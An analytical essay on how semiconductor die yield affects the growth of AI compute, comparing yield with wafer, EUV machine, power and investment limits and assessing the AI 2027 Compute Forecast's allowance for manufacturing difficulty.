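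Yield cannot exceed 100%, so improving it can add only a limited amount of compute. Raising die yield from 50% to 85%, the whole of Epoch AI's range, gives 1.7 times as many good dies. Compute that grows 2.5-fold a year increases by the same factor in seven months. Once yield is at 85%, raising it to 100% would add only another 18%. A new process usually starts with lower yield, so engineers have to make much of the gain again. If yield climbs from 50% to 85% on every process, the improvement affects the timing of each generation but adds nothing to growth over many generations.

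### AI 2027's allowance for difficulty

*AI 2027* is a scenario of rapid AI progress published by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In its supporting *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), yield affects the growth rate of compute every year. Dean expected the world's stock of AI compute to grow about 2.25-fold a year, from the equivalent of 10 million H100s in March 2025 to 100 million by the end of 2027. This rate is the product of 1.35-fold annual growth from better chips and 1.65-fold from making more of them.

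The second figure includes the allowance for yield. Dean expected the raw capacity for advanced packaging and HBM to double each year, then divided that growth by 1.2 to allow for harder manufacturing, including lower yields and the work of changing production lines for new requirements. Without this allowance, compute would grow 2.7-fold a year.

Dividing production by 1.2 each year reduces it by a factor of 1.73 over three years. If falling yield were the only cause, a yield of 90% would have to drop to 52%. Epoch AI instead reports that CoWoS-L yield improved in 2025. Taller memory stacks could lower yield repeatedly, and Dean mentions the move from 8 to 12 and then 16 layers. But four extra layers reduce yield by a factor of 1.2 only if each layer succeeds about 95.5% of the time. At the 98.2% success rate per layer implied by the August reports on Samsung's HBM4, they would reduce yield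 by only 7%.

So yield alone probably cannot justify the whole allowance. Dean also counts other costs of complexity, and future packages that stack logic dies could bring large new losses. The forecast does not divide the 1.2 among these causes, so nobody can use it to estimate the value of faster yield learning.

Dean's total has been fairly accurate so far. It put the stock at 18 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* found more than 15 million. Dean expected annual production to grow 2.3-fold in 2026 and 2.4-fold in 2027, close to the 2.5-fold growth that Epoch AI has measured since 2024.

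The forecast was less accurate about which input would run short. Dean considered it very unlikely that wafers would limit AI chip production before 2028, partly because TSMC's advanced lines had sometimes run at only 70% of capacity. Nine months later, TSMC was describing its wafers as the main bottleneck. Dean expected a wafer shortage to slow growth in chip production after 2027, from 1.65-fold to about 1.25-fold a year. That calculation leaves out die yield, which matters most when wafers are scarce.

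Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which builds on Dean's work, projects that growth in compute will slow from about 2.2-fold a year to 1.25-fold by 2031. It attributes the slowdown mainly to a shortage of EUV machines.

### Lead times and the supply of engineers

Some forecasters count yield learning as part of the time it takes to add capacity. In an essay on lead times, Epoch AI estimated that a major upgrade of an existing fab takes about two years, including the time to reach high yield. New machines take 12 to 18 months to arrive, which leaves 6 to 12 months for installation and yield learning. That is faster than the ramp of a new process, presumably because the fab's engineers already know the process. If AI-assisted diagnosis or better experiments halved those 6 to 12 months, the upgrade would take 3 to 6 months less.

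The essay also acknowledges that yield makes "lead time" hard to define. A fab may produce its first chips, with very low yield, long before it reaches full output. Epoch AI measured lead time to a point somewhere between the two, so its estimates do not isolate the delay caused by low yield.

Epoch AI mainly argues that lead times grow with the size of the investment. A company can buy tens of thousands of accelerators in about half a year, but a build-out that needs new leading-edge fabs takes four to five years. Epoch AI's best guess is that every tenfold increase in a laboratory's compute adds about a year to the lead time, although it considers a much smaller effect plausible. In its example, an AI company that current trends would give a trillion dollars' worth of compute around 2030 would reach that level around 2035 instead.

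This is the kind of lengthening delay shown in the table. At 2.5-fold annual growth, a tenfold increase takes about two and a half years. If each tenfold increase took a year longer, annual growth would fall to about 1.9-fold. Yield learning contributes to the lengthening only if production ramps get longer, and most of the increase in Epoch AI's estimates comes from construction, permits and power.

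In *Acceleration potential in the GPU design-to-manufacturing pipeline*, Negele examined the period between a chip's tape-out and its mass production on an existing process, and concluded that companies could probably shorten it further by spending more than currently makes economic sense. Each new accelerator would then arrive earlier, but growth would not speed up unless the period kept shrinking.

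Over a longer period, a shortage of skilled people may limit chip production more than a shortage of equipment. In *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt studied how far manufacturing could grow by 2034 and identified a shortage of human capital as the bottleneck. They do not name yield as a separate limit, but Hatch and Mowery found that defects fell faster where more engineers worked on experiments. A company that opens several fabs at once may therefore have enough machines for all of them but too few experienced engineers to raise yield quickly in any.

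Negele and colleagues' actual ceiling is too high to show this effect. They considered it unlikely that expanding manufacturing alone would provide a cumulative capacity of more than 10³⁶ operations by 2034. A stock of 15 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025 that grew 2.5-fold a year would perform about 2 × 10³³ operations by the end of 2034, if each ran continuously at about 10¹⁵ operations a second. That is one five-hundredth of the ceiling, so doubling or halving yield would hardly matter on that scale.

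### Yield compared with other limits

Uncertainty about how much capacity companies will build is much larger than uncertainty about yield. Creative Strategies' *In 2023-2024 We Weren’t Bullish Enough* cites an August 2023 forecast that the industry's CoWoS capacity would be 25,000 to 30,000 wafers a month in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that it was 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of that year. The forecast was too low by a factor of more than two, while mistaking a die yield of 50% for one of 85% would be an error of a factor of 1.7.

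Longer forecasts are even less certain. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) used an estimate that AI chip production would grow by a factor of 1.3 to 2 each year. That gives 7.4 million to 144 million chips a year by 2030, nearly a twentyfold range.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* did not expect chip production to stop the growth of the largest training runs before 2030, if investment continues. At current growth rates, those runs would use 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4, the leading language model of 2023, while chip production could support a run using 100,000 times as much as GPT-4. If low yield halved the number of chips, there would still be five times as many as the largest run needs. The report assumes that the biggest companies can take a large share of the supply, so other users would have fewer chips.

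Higher die yield helps with some of the other limits on compute and not with others:

| Limit | Time needed to ease it | Effect of higher die yield |
|---|---|---|
| Logic wafers | About 2 years to upgrade a fab, 4 to 5 to build one | More accelerators per wafer |
| EUV machines | 12 to 18 months for delivery | More accelerators per machine |
| Data centres | 1 to 2 years, longer for the largest | None |
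| Power | 2 to 3 years for a very large plant | None |
| Investment | Depends on the returns investors expect | Slightly cheaper accelerators |

The times are from Epoch AI's essay. The wait for a machine includes only the time needed to fill existing orders. ASML and its suppliers need longer to increase the number of machines they can make.

Power does not look like the tightest limit at present. The safety report projected that energy shortages would not prevent further growth in the largest training runs this decade, and TSMC said in January that its big cloud customers had begun planning their electricity supply five or six years earlier. A particular data centre can still wait years for a power connection, and until it gets one, its extra accelerators from better yield will sit in storage.

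Investment could come to limit the growth of AI compute more than yield does. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* says that spending on AI infrastructure is approaching $1 trillion a year and that much faster growth in compute production would require dramatic economic changes. Better die yield would make compute only slightly cheaper. Raising it from 50% to 85% cuts the cost of logic dies by 41%, but logic was only 13% of component costs in 2025, so an accelerator's components would cost about 6% less, and the percentage saving on a whole data centre would be smaller.

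Fab capacity takes longer to expand, and TSMC is spending heavily on it. The company plans capital expenditure of $60 to $64 billion in 2026 and has nearly 25 construction projects under way. Over the next few years, it intends to build 13 advanced fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan and another five or six abroad. A new fab can add far more wafers than yield learning can recover from an existing one, but it takes several years to build, and engineers then have to raise its yield too.

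The supply of EUV machines may become the main limit on AI compute towards the end of the decade. *Chip Manufacturing Constraints as a Structural Barrier to Orbital Compute*, a research summary of analysts' figures, gives forecasts of 64 to 67 machines in 2026, 80 to 85 in 2027 and slightly over 100 a year by 2030. *Semiconductor Supply Chain Bottlenecks*, notes on an interview with SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel, places the EUV shortage in 2028 to 2030, after the current shortage of logic wafers and memory. Patel estimates that making enough chips for a gigawatt of AI computing takes 3.5 machines, so the roughly 700 machines in existence by 2030 could support at most 200 gigawatts.

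The number of machines needed per gigawatt depends on yield. Suppose Patel's estimate assumes that 60% of dies work. If engineers raised yield to 80%, a gigawatt would need about 2.6 machines, and the same 700 machines could support nearly 270 gigawatts. The real gain would be smaller, because some of the machines make memory, which has its own yield.
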